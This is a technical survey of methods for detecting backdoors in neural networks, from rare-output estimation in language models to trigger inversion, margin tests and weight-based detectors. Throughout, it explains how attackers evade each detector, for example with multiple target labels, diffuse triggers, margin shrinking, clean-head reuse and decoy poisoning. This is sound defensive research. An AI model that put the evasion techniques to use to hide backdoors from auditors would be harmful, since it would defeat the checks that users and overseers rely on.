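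Wu and Hilton studied small transformers, the type of network used in language models, with one to four layers. They estimated how often a particular token (a word or part of a word) would be the model's top prediction. One method, importance sampling, draws inputs from a distribution that makes the rare output more common, then gives each hit less weight to correct for the change. The other fits a distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolates to the rare output. Both did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling did best.

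Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same test again, with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Importance sampling often estimated the probability of the rarest tokens as exactly zero because it found no input that produced them. The best earlier extrapolation method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate the probabilities.

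At each stage, their own method keeps the activations closest to producing the token and makes varied copies of them for the next stage. It then multiplies together the fractions that pass each stage to estimate the token's probability. Ten stages that each keep a tenth would give a probability of 10⁻¹⁰. The estimates were less biased than those of the extrapolation method but more scattered from token to token. Which method scored better depended on how heavily the scoring penalised underestimates.

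For a backdoor tester, wrongly estimating zero is more dangerous than overestimating, and Parulekar and Liu suggest that cautious auditors may prefer a method that overestimates. They also warn that their method may find activations that no real input can produce, and they don't regard its estimates as guarantees.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applied importance sampling to larger models, but for a different problem: estimating how often a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt when its answers are sampled at random. The method altered the model's activations to make harmful answers more likely, then corrected the estimate for this change. It took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling. Harmlessly rewording a prompt could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so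 a low estimate for a prompt without the trigger gives little assurance about the same prompt with it.

One can also estimate the probability of a rare output without using any samples. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) model the inputs as Gaussian noise and calculate from the weights how each layer changes their distribution. They tested this on networks with random weights and four hidden layers of 256 units. With about as much compute as 5,695 random samples would take, the method estimated probabilities of about 1 in 570,000 with a typical error under 30%, whereas that many samples would usually include no cases.

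A backdoored network doesn't have random weights, however. Wu and colleagues list trained and adversarially chosen networks as open problems. They think both will probably require knowing the training history or how the adversary selected the weights, and the tester knows neither. Their method also requires a mathematical description of the input distribution, and the tester has only examples from it. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) reports some progress on trained two-layer networks, but these are much simpler than the networks a tester would normally receive.

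No efficient method is likely to be accurate for every network. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) explains that accurate estimation is at least NP-hard, so an efficient general method would also solve many problems that most computer scientists believe have no efficient solution. In one of its examples, a model misbehaves whenever its input satisfies a certain logical formula. Finding out whether any such input exists may be infeasible even when the formula is known. The Center hopes that estimates can still be good enough to reveal deliberate misbehaviour if they account for how training selected the weights.

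## Searching for the trigger by optimisation

A tester who cannot try every trigger can use trigger inversion to search for one that works. The method starts with an arbitrary change to the clean images and adjusts it in small steps until the network gives most of the changed images the same target label. At each step, the gradient shows how to alter each pixel of the change to make that label more probable.

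Reese and colleagues describe a TrojAI study of why the search can succeed without an example of the trigger. The outputs of backdoored networks often change slowly around inputs that carry the trigger. Patterns close to the planted one therefore tend to activate the backdoor too, so the search does not have to find the exact trigger.

### Neural Cleanse

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, represented a trigger by two arrays of numbers, and many later methods do the same. The pattern Δ holds a colour for every pixel. The mask m holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, which sets how far the pattern replaces the image there. The altered image is

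x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ,

calculated separately for each pixel. Where m is 0 the pixel stays as it was, and where m is 1 the pattern replaces it completely. For a 3-by-3 white square, m is 1 at nine pixels and 0 elsewhere. Fractional values let the search enlarge, shrink or move the trigger gradually, which gradient methods require.

For a given target label t, the search looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

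ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ·|m|,

averaged over the clean images. The loss ℓ is small when the network gives label t a high probability. The size |m| is the sum of all the mask values, so the white square has size 9. The weight λ sets how heavily size counts. If it is too high, the mask shrinks until the trigger stops working, and if it is too low, the mask stays needlessly large. Neural Cleanse therefore adjusts λ during the search so that more than 99% of the clean images receive label t. This requirement plays the part of the threshold θ.

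The method runs one search for each possible target label. Nearly every search can reach a 99% success rate, because a large enough mask can replace the whole image with a picture of the target class. The success rate therefore can't distinguish a backdoored label from an ordinary one, so Neural Cleanse compares the mask sizes. In effect, it fixes θ and estimates, for each label, how large a change the trigger family T must allow to contain a working trigger.

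If someone planted a trigger of size 9 for label "7", the smallest working mask for "7" cannot be larger than about 9. For the other labels, the mask has to override what the image shows. Wang and colleagues assume that this takes a much larger change, so the backdoored label should stand out.

### The outlier test on ten labels

Neural Cleanse uses the median absolute deviation to decide whether a mask is unusually small. It takes the median of the mask sizes, measures each size's distance from it, and takes the median of those distances. Multiplying this by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. A label's anomaly index is the distance of its mask size from the median, divided by this scaled deviation. The method flags a label if its index exceeds 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

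Suppose the ten searches on the digit classifier with the white-square backdoor give these invented mask sizes.

| Target label | Mask size | Distance from median | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 1 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 52 | 15 | 1.26 |
| 2 | 74 | 7 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 61 | 6 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 79 | 12 | 1.01 |
| 5 | 66 | 1 | 0.08 |
| 6 | 71 | 4 | 0.34 |
| 7 | 8 | 59 | 4.97 |
| 8 | 58 | 9 | 0.76 |
| 9 | 83 | 16 | 1.35 |

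The two middle sizes are 66 and 68, so the median is 67. The two middle distances are 7 and 9, so the median absolute deviation is 8, and 8 × 1.4826 is 11.86. Label "7" has an index of 59/11.86, or 4.97, and is the only label with an index above 2. Medians suit this test because one extreme value hardly changes them. With the mean and standard deviation, the tiny mask would inflate the spread, and its index would be only about 2.5.

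Wang and colleagues state that a value with an index above 2 has a more than 95% probability of being an outlier. But in a normal distribution, 2.3% of ordinary values fall that far below the median, so a clean network with ten labels would have roughly a one-in-five chance of at least one flag.

In the 2019 experiments, the largest index was above 3 in all six backdoored networks and below 2 in the matching clean ones. The planted triggers covered about 1% of the image in four of the networks and 7% in the other two. The team first searched with the training images, which a tester would not have. They then got similar results with half of the test images, which for a classifier of 65 people's faces was 325 images, about five per person.

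The search time grows with the number of labels. For a face classifier with 1,283 labels, the search took 14.6 seconds per label, or 5.2 hours in total, on one graphics processor of the time. Stopping most searches early and finishing only the promising ones reduced this to 1.3 hours. For the largest networks, a full search could take up to 17 days.

The triggers found this way worked more than 97.5% of the time, but they were not always the planted ones. In one face classifier, the planted square had a size of 3,481, but the search found a trigger of size 311 in a different part of the image. This difference doesn't affect the answer to the formal question.

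### Where the size assumption fails

The outlier test can miss a large trigger. If the smallest working mask for label "7" had been 45 instead of 8, its index would have been 1.85 and the network would have passed, even with a trigger that works 99% of the time. Wang and colleagues found that, in a traffic-sign classifier with images 32 pixels wide, the test stopped detecting the planted white square once it was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, because its mask was no longer unusually small.

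Diffuse triggers cause the same difficulty without being conspicuous. An overlay that replaces 10% of every pixel's value in a 28-by-28 image has a mask size of 78, larger than seven of the nine ordinary masks in the table. The test would miss it unless the network also responded to some smaller change.

An attacker can also plant backdoors for several labels, so that small masks no longer stand out. Suppose five of the ten labels had masks of 8 to 12 and the rest kept their sizes of 68 to 83. The median would fall to 40, and the smallest mask would have an index of only 0.70. In the traffic-sign classifier, the outlier test became unreliable once more than eight of the 43 labels had backdoors. The searches still recovered a working trigger for every backdoored label, and Wang and colleagues suggest that a cautious tester could inspect these triggers by eye.

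With two labels, the outlier test cannot flag either one. Both mask sizes are equally far from their median, so the median absolute deviation equals that distance and both indices are 1/1.4826, or about 0.67, however different the masks are.

Natural backdoors produce false positives. Suppose a clean digit classifier had the mask sizes in the table, except 65 for "7" and 40 for "1". Label "1" would have an index of 2.8, although nobody planted a backdoor and a mask of 40 is not small.

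If a Neural Cleanse search finds no outlier, T may still contain a working trigger. The size of each mask it finds is only an upper bound on the size of the smallest working mask, which could be far smaller if gradient descent stopped at a poor solution. The method can also find a trigger that meets θ but discard it because the masks for the other labels are similar in size.

### Searching between pairs of classes

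Neural Cleanse looks for a trigger that works on images from every other class. An attacker can therefore defeat it with a trigger that works only on images from a single source class. Xiang and colleagues instead run a separate search for each pair of source class s and target label t. They add the same perturbation, a small positive or negative change to each pixel, to all the clean images from s.

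The perturbation starts at zero and follows the gradient of the average probability of t. The search stops once a fixed fraction of the images, 80% in the main experiments, receive label t. This fraction is θ in the one-class version of the question. The search has no size penalty to tune, because a perturbation that starts at zero and stops at the first success usually stays small.

Ten classes give 90 perturbation sizes. The test takes the reciprocal of each, so that an unusually small perturbation becomes an unusually large value, and fits a gamma distribution (a skewed curve for positive numbers) to the 81 smallest reciprocals. It leaves out the other nine because a single backdoored label could account for that many pairs, and it corrects the fit for having used only the lower values. If G(r) is the fitted probability that an ordinary pair has a reciprocal of r or less, the p-value for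 the largest one is

p = 1 − G(r)⁹⁰.

The exponent accounts for the possibility that any of the 90 pairs could be extreme by chance, assuming the pairs are independent. For p to fall below 0.05, an ordinary pair must have less than about a 1 in 1,750 chance of exceeding the largest reciprocal.

Xiang and colleagues tested this in 2020 on classifiers of small colour photographs, with 25 networks for each kind of attack and 25 clean ones. For two kinds of trigger (four altered pixels and a faint chessboard over the whole image), the main version identified 92% of the single-source backdoors, along with the correct pair of classes. It found all the backdoors that affected every source class and flagged none of the clean networks. The team also ran Neural Cleanse with an 80% requirement, and it found 36% of the four-pixel backdoors and 16% of the single-source chessboards. It flagged four of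 the 25 clean networks, close to the one in five that a normal distribution would predict.

The experiments used 100 clean images per class. Accuracy was stable with more than 25 images per class and over 80% with ten. Testing one network took about 12 minutes, compared with 15 for Neural Cleanse. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of classes, but each search uses images from only one class and usually needs fewer steps.

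The search can detect a backdoor even if the planted trigger is not small. When Xiang and colleagues planted a chessboard pattern six times stronger than necessary, the search found a version about a twelfth as strong that still worked. They expect the method to miss large visible objects such as a tennis ball or a pair of glasses, because adding one may change an image more than the perturbations that move images between ordinary pairs of classes. A network that passes could therefore still have a visible trigger. It could also have several backdoored labels, because the statistical test assumes at most one. Xiang and colleagues also warn that the method could raise a false alarm when two classes are naturally similar, because a small perturbation may be enough to move images from one to the other.

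### A test for two classes

*Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2022), by the same team, removes the need to compare labels with each other. For each clean image of a class, the method looks for the smallest change that makes the network give the image the other label. It then applies that change to the other images of the class and measures the fraction that also switch. The average of this fraction over the images is called the expected transferability.

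In a clean network, the smallest change that moves one image to a given label is usually too specific or too weak to work on another image. In a backdoored network, the smallest change for each image may be the trigger, which works on all of them. The method flags a label if the expected transferability towards it, the probability that a change found for one image also works on another, is above one half.

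The one-half threshold comes from considering two random images of the class and the changes found for them. Let M be the probability that each change also works on the other image, and N the probability that neither does. In the remaining cases only one change transfers, and by symmetry it is equally likely to be either. The expected transferability is therefore

M + (1 − M − N)/2 = 1/2 + (M − N)/2.

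It exceeds one half exactly when M is greater than N. It is 0.125 when M is 5% and N is 80%, and 0.875 when the two figures are swapped. No theorem guarantees that N is larger in every clean network, but the team supports this expectation with experiments on pairs of images in six clean networks. A change that worked on both images usually had to be larger than the change needed for either image alone.

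With 20 clean images per class, the method correctly identified 239 of 250 backdoored two-class networks, along with all their target labels. The team chose between a perturbation search and a patch search based on the kind of trigger it had planted. On 145 clean networks, the perturbation search raised no false alarms and the patch search raised 14. A tester doesn't know the kind of trigger, so they would have to run both searches.

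The program repeats each image's search from different random starting points to find as many transferable changes as possible. With twenty images, it can repeat the search up to 76 times per image. Treating all the other classes as one large class extends the method to more labels and several simultaneous backdoors. In nine such networks, with one to three images per class, the highest score ranged from 0.65 to 0.99, whereas three clean networks scored at most 0.27.

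A low score shows only that the changes found for individual images do not transfer to other images. The test would miss a large trigger that works on every image but is not the smallest change for any of them.

### Searching in feature space

An image warp changes every pixel, and does so differently in each image, so no single mask and pattern can describe it. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) looked for such triggers in the network's features, the activations of an inner layer. In six backdoored networks, they found that most triggered images had similar values in a small group of features, whatever else the images showed.

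The FeatureRE method splits the network after its last convolutional layer, which outputs the features from which the final layers choose a label. The search optimises a mask that selects at most about 5% of these features, together with a second neural network that alters the images. It adds a penalty when the second network changes an image too much or when the masked features vary too much between altered images. The average of the masked features becomes the pattern. The program then writes the pattern into the features of clean images and flags the network if more than 80% of these images receive the target label.

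FeatureRE thus applies a threshold directly to a success rate, but it measures that rate by overwriting features rather than altering images. A network might respond to feature values that no permitted change to an image can produce. To answer the formal question, a tester would have to run the altered images through the whole network and count the successes again.

The method needs about ten clean images per class, and its accuracy dropped with fewer. It takes a lot of computation because it trains an image-altering network for each pair of classes. In 2022 the method's average accuracy was 93%. An attacker who knew the method could reduce this to 65% by training the backdoor to share features with ordinary images. But the backdoored network's accuracy on clean images was then 87%, compared with 94% after an ordinary patch attack. A failed search rules out only the alterations that the image-altering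 network could learn within the size limits. In the experiments, tighter limits produced more misses and looser ones more false positives.

*UNICORN* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023), by the same group, optimises a transformation from pixels to another representation along with the mask and pattern. A small change to an image's frequencies, for example, affects every pixel but would be a simple patch if the image were represented by its frequencies. According to Reese and colleagues, the triggers UNICORN found had an average success rate of 95.60% in tests with eight kinds of attack and nine network designs. A high success rate on backdoored networks gives no information about how often the method would wrongly flag a clean one.

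UNICORN uses a small clean set and searches for a trigger one label at a time. It covers a much broader family of triggers than Neural Cleanse, so a failed search is evidence against more kinds of trigger. But the search is harder because the transformation adds many more variables to optimise, and it can still miss a trigger.

### Separating backdoor features from ordinary ones

Searching for a trigger for each possible target label is slow when there are hundreds of labels. *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) avoids this with a method called BTI-DBF, which starts with the correct labels of the clean images. It learns a mask that divides the network's features into two groups. The network should classify clean images correctly from one group and incorrectly from the other.

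The method then trains a generator to alter the images so that the ordinary features stay nearly the same while the other features change as much as possible. Neither step requires a guess at the target label. If the network has a backdoor and the features were divided correctly, the altered images should activate the backdoor, and their new labels indicate the target.

*BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found a flaw in the first step of BTI-DBF. A mask that puts every feature in the ordinary group gives excellent classifications, and nothing in the objective prevents it, so the backdoor group may be empty. The paper found that BTI-DBF could miss simple patch triggers, whose features differ little from ordinary ones, and fixed the problem by penalising the size of the mask.

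BAN also disturbs the network itself, multiplying the weights and constants of each neuron (one of the units that make up a layer) by factors close to 1, chosen to cause as many errors as possible on clean images. The errors spread over many labels in a clean network but tend to collect at the target label in a backdoored one, because the disturbance activates the backdoor. BAN combines this with the mask, so that the final layer uses only the suspected backdoor features, and flags the network if it then assigns most of the images to one label.

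BAN assumes access to only a few clean images. In a 2024 comparison with BTI-DBF, it was 1.37 times as fast on small photographs and 5.11 times as fast on a 200-class version of ImageNet, and it detected 9.99% more backdoors on average. But its detection step produces no trigger, so it gives no success rate to compare with θ. A flag is therefore only a reason to start searching for a trigger. A backdoored network can also pass because the backdoor shares most of its features with ordinary images, or because the disturbance fails to activate the backdoor.

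### DeBackdoor: optimising the success rate itself

The methods above mostly judge a network by properties such as a trigger's size or how well it transfers. DeBackdoor, by Popovic and colleagues, uses the trigger's success rate instead. It searches a stated family of triggers for the one with the highest success rate and classifies the network as backdoored if that rate exceeds 95%. This comes closest to the decision problem as posed. DeBackdoor is meant for a developer without white-box access, so it only needs to run the network on inputs (forward passes).

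The tester defines the trigger family with templates. For patches, the search varies the position, size, shape and colours. For blended triggers, it varies a faint pattern over the whole image. For warps, it varies a grid of 3 by 3 to 6 by 6 points that controls how the image stretches. The search has to find only 18 to 72 numbers for a grid, although the resulting warp moves every pixel and changes each image differently. The search also limits the size of the change, as it must for any T.

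The plain success rate makes a poor objective because small improvements to a trigger often change no labels, which leaves the rate exactly where it was. DeBackdoor therefore uses a smoothed version. For each triggered image, let s be the probability of the target label minus the highest probability of any other label. The image counts as a success if s is positive. The smoothed rate is the average of

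1 / (1 + e^(−λs))

over the images, where λ controls the smoothing and has nothing to do with the size weight in Neural Cleanse. With λ at 10, an image with s at −0.3 contributes 0.05. If a small change to the trigger raises s to −0.1, the contribution rises to 0.27, although the label is still the same. A clear success with s at 0.5 contributes 0.99.

Popovic and colleagues report a correlation of 0.9998 between the smoothed and plain rates and give 0.6 as the best value of λ. That value can't apply to the formula as written, because s is at most 1 and the smoothed rate would never exceed 0.65. To get their scores above 95%, they must have used a different scale, perhaps the network's raw outputs instead of probabilities.

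The search uses simulated annealing. It starts with a random trigger and repeatedly proposes a small random change, such as recolouring one pixel or moving the patch. It keeps every change that raises the smoothed rate. Early on, it also keeps many changes that lower the rate, which helps it escape mediocre solutions, but it does so less often as the search continues. The program runs a separate search for each target label. For a backdoor that affects only one class, it uses images from that class and repeats the search for each pair of classes.

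The standard setting uses 32 clean images and 10,000 steps, which requires about 320,000 forward passes per label if the program stores the current trigger's score. On one graphics processor, a patch search took 16 to 66 seconds per label, depending on the network. Searching all 43 labels of a traffic-sign classifier would take about 43 minutes for one template. Searching all 1,806 pairs of classes at the same speed would take about 30 hours, though the searches can run in parallel.

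Popovic and colleagues tested the method on several thousand networks, including 2,000 from the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition. They used the area under the ROC curve to measure how well the scores ranked the networks. This area is the chance that a random backdoored network scores higher than a random clean one. It was 1.0 on every dataset for blended triggers and warps. For patches, it was also 1.0 except on handwritten digits, where it was 0.9.

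The triggers planted in the digit networks were patches of up to 10 by 10 pixels in images 28 pixels wide, and T had to be large enough to include them. A patch that size can redraw the digit. On clean networks, the search placed its patches in the middle of the image, where the digit is. When the method named the wrong target label for a backdoored digit network, that label was always "8", probably because other digits are easy to turn into an 8. The competition scored these natural backdoors as errors, although any that reach θ count as backdoors under the formal question.

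DeBackdoor can rank networks perfectly and still miss some backdoored networks at the 95% threshold. The LIRA attack uses a generator to compute different noise for each image. DeBackdoor has no template for this, so it looks for a single fixed noise pattern. The best patterns averaged between 59.3% and 98.6% on the backdoored networks and at most 16% on the clean ones. The ranking was perfect, but the average was below 95% in four of the six groups of backdoored networks.

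Popovic and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold when a template is only approximate. Someone testing a single network has no clean networks from which to judge how far they can safely lower it. For this tester, a score of 60% means that no fixed pattern in T is known to reach θ, but a trigger outside T may still work nearly every time.

The approximate search succeeds as often as it does because planting one trigger usually makes a network respond to others as well. The patches DeBackdoor found were usually more effective than the planted ones, and most had quite different textures. The method could also detect a backdoor that affected only pictures of rams in green meadows, even though it had no template for meadows.

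In further tests with patches, blended patterns and colour filters, the method found every backdoor in networks trained on 20 ImageNet classes, with no false positives. On traffic signs, it found only 76% of the blended triggers and 74% of the colour filters that affected a single source class. The false positive rate was at most 4% in all these tests.

When DeBackdoor reports a backdoor, it also returns a trigger, which the tester should still check on fresh images. A tester who has the weights could also use gradients to improve the smoothed rate, at least for templates with continuous settings such as colours and warp grids.

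A "no" is weaker evidence than a "yes", because the search may have missed a working trigger in T, as it apparently did in about a quarter of the single-source traffic-sign cases with blended patterns and filters. Popovic and colleagues point out that simulated annealing provably reaches the best solution if it runs long enough, but not necessarily within 10,000 steps. They compare the method to antivirus software, which can miss a new kind of attack until someone adds a suitable template.

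## Looking for traces without reconstructing a trigger

A trigger search can fail if the trigger family T contains nothing close to the planted trigger. Some detectors avoid choosing T by looking for a side effect of the backdoor, such as unusually confident outputs or unusual weights. These detectors are often faster than a search and can respond to kinds of trigger that nobody anticipated. But like BAN, they return no trigger for the tester to measure.

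### Maximum-margin detection

Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, look for a label that the network can give with unusual confidence. They use the logits, which are the scores that the last layer calculates for each label before converting them to probabilities. If g_c(x) is the logit of label c for input x, the margin of c is

g_c(x) − (the largest logit of any other label).

A label's margin is its logit minus the highest logit among the other labels. If the logit of "7" is 12 and the next highest is 9, the margin of "7" is 3. For each label, the program searches for the input with the largest possible margin. It runs gradient ascent from 30 random images, keeping every pixel within the permitted range, and records the largest margin it finds. The search needs no clean data.

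Wang and colleagues expect the target label to have an unusually large maximum margin because the poisoned training images all contain the same trigger, while the ordinary features of a class vary much more. Images of birds, for example, differ in species, pose and lighting. The network therefore overfits to the trigger, which raises the logit of the target label and lowers the others.

They support this with a linear classifier, in which each logit is a weighted sum of the pixels. Suppose it classifies every training image with a margin of at least m. For an image x from source class s and a target label t,

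g_s(x) − g_t(x) ≥ m.

The attacker adds the trigger v to the image and changes its label to t, so after training

g_t(x + v) − g_s(x + v) ≥ m.

Adding the two inequalities cancels x and leaves

g_t(v) − g_s(v) ≥ 2m.

The trigger alone therefore favours t over s by at least 2m, twice the minimum margin of an ordinary image. This makes it plausible that the target label has a large margin but doesn't prove that its margin is the largest, since an ordinary image's margin can exceed the minimum by any amount.

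To judge whether the largest margin is unusual, the method uses the same kind of test as the search between pairs of classes, this time with a gamma distribution fitted to the maximum margins of all the other labels. If the fitted probability of a margin of r or less is H(r) and there are K labels, the p-value for the largest margin r is

p = 1 − H(r)ᴷ⁻¹.

The method flags the network if p is below 0.05 and names the label with the largest margin as the target. The paper calls this 5% level θ, but this level is unrelated to the success-rate threshold.

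Suppose the maximum margins of the digit classifier's other nine labels average 20, with a standard deviation of 4. If the maximum margin of "7" is 40, an ordinary label would have about a 1 in 29,000 chance of exceeding it, and p is about 0.0003. If the maximum margin of "7" is 30, p is about 0.11 and the network passes.

In tests on small colour photographs, MM-BD detected an average of 91.3% of backdoored networks across ten kinds of attack, counting only cases where it also named the right target label. It flagged four of 30 clean networks, more than the 5% expected from the p-value threshold. Wang and colleagues attribute the excess to fitting the distribution to only nine margins. Requiring p to be below 0.005 removed the false positives but reduced detection to 82.3%. Testing a network took 27 seconds on average, compared with 308 for Neural Cleanse. With 200 labels, MM-BD took about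 eight minutes and Neural Cleanse about three hours.

The test doesn't work if every label is the target of some backdoor, because then no label has an ordinary margin for comparison. It can also flag a clean network if one class had far more training images than the others.

A flag can shorten the search for a trigger by indicating which label to try first, but it does not resolve the formal question.

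### Large margins and strong triggers

Wang and colleagues limit their claim to attacks with a high enough success rate. They tested this with an attack that adds the trigger only to images of the target class and leaves the labels correct. The attacker also disturbs the ordinary features of these images to make the network rely on the trigger.

| Poisoning rate | Attack success rate | Networks detected |
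|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 11.3% | 1 of 10 |
| 1.5% | 65.1% | 6 of 10 |
| 6% | 88.3% | 8 of 10 |
| 25% | 94.1% | 10 of 10 |

With more poisoned images, the network sees the trigger more often, which increases both the trigger's success rate and the margin. But the margin does not measure the success rate. With θ at 90%, MM-BD flagged six of ten networks whose planted trigger worked only about 65% of the time.

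A backdoor and a large margin can also be separated on purpose. Wang and colleagues retrained a backdoored network to shrink the margin of the target label and enlarge the others. The trigger still worked 96.0% of the time, but the p-value was 0.34, so the network passed. They then trained a clean network to have a very large margin for one label, and its p-value was about 10⁻¹¹. They argue that an honest trainer would have no reason to do this. Training a network to evade the detector was also slow. One pass through the training data took 642 minutes, compared with 35 minutes for a complete ordinary training run of 60 passes.

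### Removing the ordinary features of a class

The target label can also fail to stand out when the attacker makes no such effort. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) point out in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* that ordinary features contribute to every label's margin, while the trigger contributes only to the target label's. If another class has very distinctive features, its margin may be as large as the target label's.

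They propose removing the contribution of ordinary features, which is simple in a linear classifier. A label's highest possible logit on an input of length 1 is the length of its weight vector. Suppose an ordinary label has the weights (3, 0) and the target label has (2, 1.5), where the first number is the weight on the label's own ordinary features and the second is the weight on the trigger. The lengths are 3 and 2.5, so the target label looks less suspicious. If the search can only use inputs without those ordinary features, the highest logits are 0 and 1.5, so the target label looks more suspicious.

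In a deep network, the method approximates this with the clean images. For each label, it learns a mask that selects the label's ordinary features in the last convolutional layer, much as BTI-DBF does for all labels at once. The method then searches for the image z that maximises

margin(z) − λ·C(z).

The penalty C(z) is the average cosine similarity between the features of z and the selected features of the clean images. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The method counts negative values as 0. The weight λ sets how strongly the search avoids ordinary features. The rest of the test is the same as in MM-BD.

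Yang and colleagues tested the method with ten clean images per class. They made the task hard by using roughly the lowest poisoning rate that still gave a success rate of about 90%. The following results are for backdoors that affect one source class of small colour photographs. They cover ten networks for each trigger and five runs on each network.

| Trigger | Detected by MM-BD | Detected with ordinary features removed |
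|---|---|---|
| Patch | 66% | 96% |
| Faint chessboard | 32% | 78% |
| Single altered pixel | 68% | 100% |
| Blended patch | 52% | 84% |
| Image warp | 0% | 20% |
| Reduced colours with dithering | 0% | 36% |

The false positive rate fell from 14% to 4%. It also fell from 24% to 14% on traffic signs and from 22% to 12% on a 40-class set of photographs. The gains were generally smaller for triggers that affect every class, and detection of image warps that affect every class fell from 90% to 88% in the small photographs. The calculation took only a little longer than MM-BD. The false positive rate was 30% with one clean image per class and 8% with five.

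Yang and colleagues added the same penalty to Neural Cleanse, which raised its detection rate from 26% to 54% for warps that affect every class. This version still produces a trigger whose success rate the tester can measure.

Removing ordinary features makes a faint trace easier to detect, but the trace can still be faint when the trigger's success rate is high. The trigger that reduces an image's colours worked 99.6% of the time when it affected every class and the poisoning rate was 1%. MM-BD missed it in every run, and the improved version detected it in 36% of runs. At a poisoning rate of 10%, MM-BD detected it in 66% of runs and the improved version in 88%. A higher success rate cannot explain much of this increase, because the trigger already worked almost every time at the 1% poisoning rate.

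An attacker can also weaken the trace by putting the trigger on images from other classes and leaving their labels correct, as TrojAI's test team did. Yang and colleagues tried this with a patch that affected one source class. As the share of these extra images rose from zero to 0.3% of the training set, the attack's success rate on the source class fell only from 92.2% to 88.9%, but detection fell from 96% to 46%. One possible reason is that the attack now depends on features of the source class as well as the trigger, so the trigger alone adds less to the target label's logit.

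### Reading the weights of the last layer

Some detectors don't run the network at all. In most classifiers, the last layer calculates the logit of label i as w_i·h + b_i, where h is the list of features from the previous layer, w_i is the label's weight vector and b_i is a constant called the bias. Suppose that the trigger changes the features from h to h + δ. For the target label t to beat another label j, the network needs

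(w_t − w_j)·h + (w_t − w_j)·δ + (b_t − b_j) > 0.

The first term comes from the ordinary image. It is usually negative if the image belongs to class j, because otherwise the network would misclassify the image even without the trigger. Training can make the sum positive by lengthening w_t, turning it towards δ, raising b_t, or making δ larger in the earlier layers.

*Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found that a backdoor's effect on the last layer depended on the trigger and the architecture. In one network, the target label had an unusually large bias but a normal average weight. This may be why an earlier detector that used only the average weight found just 64.1% of the backdoors in the paper's tests, with a false positive rate of 11.4%.

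The detector DFBScanner calculates up to 62 statistics for each label, including the average weight, the length of the weight vector, the bias and the similarity to other labels' weights. It averages them to get one score per label. It then uses cosine similarity to compare the list of scores with the average list for clean networks, and flags the network if the two are too different. The label with the highest score is the suspected target.

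This takes about one millisecond per network on an ordinary processor. In a test with 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean networks, DFBScanner detected 97.2% of the backdoors with a false positive rate of 0.95%. On the full collection of 4,320 backdoored and 382 clean networks, it detected the same share, but the false positive rate was 4.2%. In the smaller test, MM-BD detected only 38.7% of the backdoors and wrongly flagged 21.4% of the clean networks. This is far worse than in its original tests, which Yu and colleagues note covered only a few architectures.

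DFBScanner needs no images, but choosing its statistics and thresholds for each combination of architecture and dataset requires other networks. The team trained 160 clean and 864 backdoored networks for this purpose. A tester with one network and a few images per class does not have such a collection.

In another experiment, the team compared the networks in a collection with each other instead of using these reference networks. The test included three backdoored networks for each of six architectures, all trained on small photographs. The method found 17 of these 18 networks and flagged none of the 126 clean ones. This approach could help a model repository that holds many networks trained for the same task, but not someone with a single network.

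### Sending random features through the last layers

*Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents HTell, a detector that observes how the end of the network behaves instead of reading its weights. HTell separates the head, which turns features into labels, from the rest of the network and feeds the head random numbers in place of features. The numbers come from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1 if the architecture's features are never negative, and usually from a normal distribution otherwise.

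For most architectures, a label's score is its average probability over all the random inputs. A ten-label head that treated the labels evenly would give each an average of 10%. If "7" had an average of 40%, an unusually large part of the feature space would lead to "7", which HTell treats as a sign of a backdoor. The detector flags the network if the highest average exceeds a threshold, which was 17.9% in one test with ten labels.

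HTell detected 99.0% of 4,850 backdoored networks and wrongly flagged 2.1% of 426 clean ones, taking 12.7 milliseconds per network. It also depends on reference networks. Yu and colleagues used 85 clean and 485 backdoored networks to choose its random distributions, scores and thresholds, and they acknowledge that this is difficult for new architectures.

An attacker can evade both detectors by keeping the head of a clean network and training only the earlier layers on poisoned data. Against this attack, HTell's detection rate fell to 10.7% on small photographs and 5.0% on traffic signs, while the attack success rate changed by only about half a percentage point. DFBScanner's fell to 11.7% and 2.5%, but in those tests the attack success rate also fell by 8 to 9 percentage points. If the whole head comes from a clean network, the attack changes neither its weights nor its responses to random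 numbers, so the few remaining detections cannot be a response to the trigger.

When the team fed the random numbers into the network one block earlier, HTell's detection rate recovered to 92.1% and 89.3%. The attacker could try to leave that block as it was in the clean network too, but this would leave fewer layers for the backdoor.

Even when the head shows a trace, the trace doesn't give a success rate. A large region for "7" means that many lists of features lead to "7", but whether any trigger in T can move ordinary images into that region depends on the earlier layers.

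### Images unlike the training data

A backdoored network may also be overconfident about images that belong to none of its classes. In *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues argue that poisoning creates "blind spots", where the network is confident about inputs unlike its training data. Their method, TRODO, measures how easily a small change to an unfamiliar image makes the network confident about it.

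If the tester has clean images, the program distorts each one in several ways until it no longer belongs to its class but still looks somewhat similar. Without clean images, it distorts pictures from a public dataset. It then uses gradients to change each distorted image, within a fixed distance, to raise the highest probability the network gives any label. The score is the average increase in this probability, so a rise in the average from 12% to 85% gives a score of 0.73.

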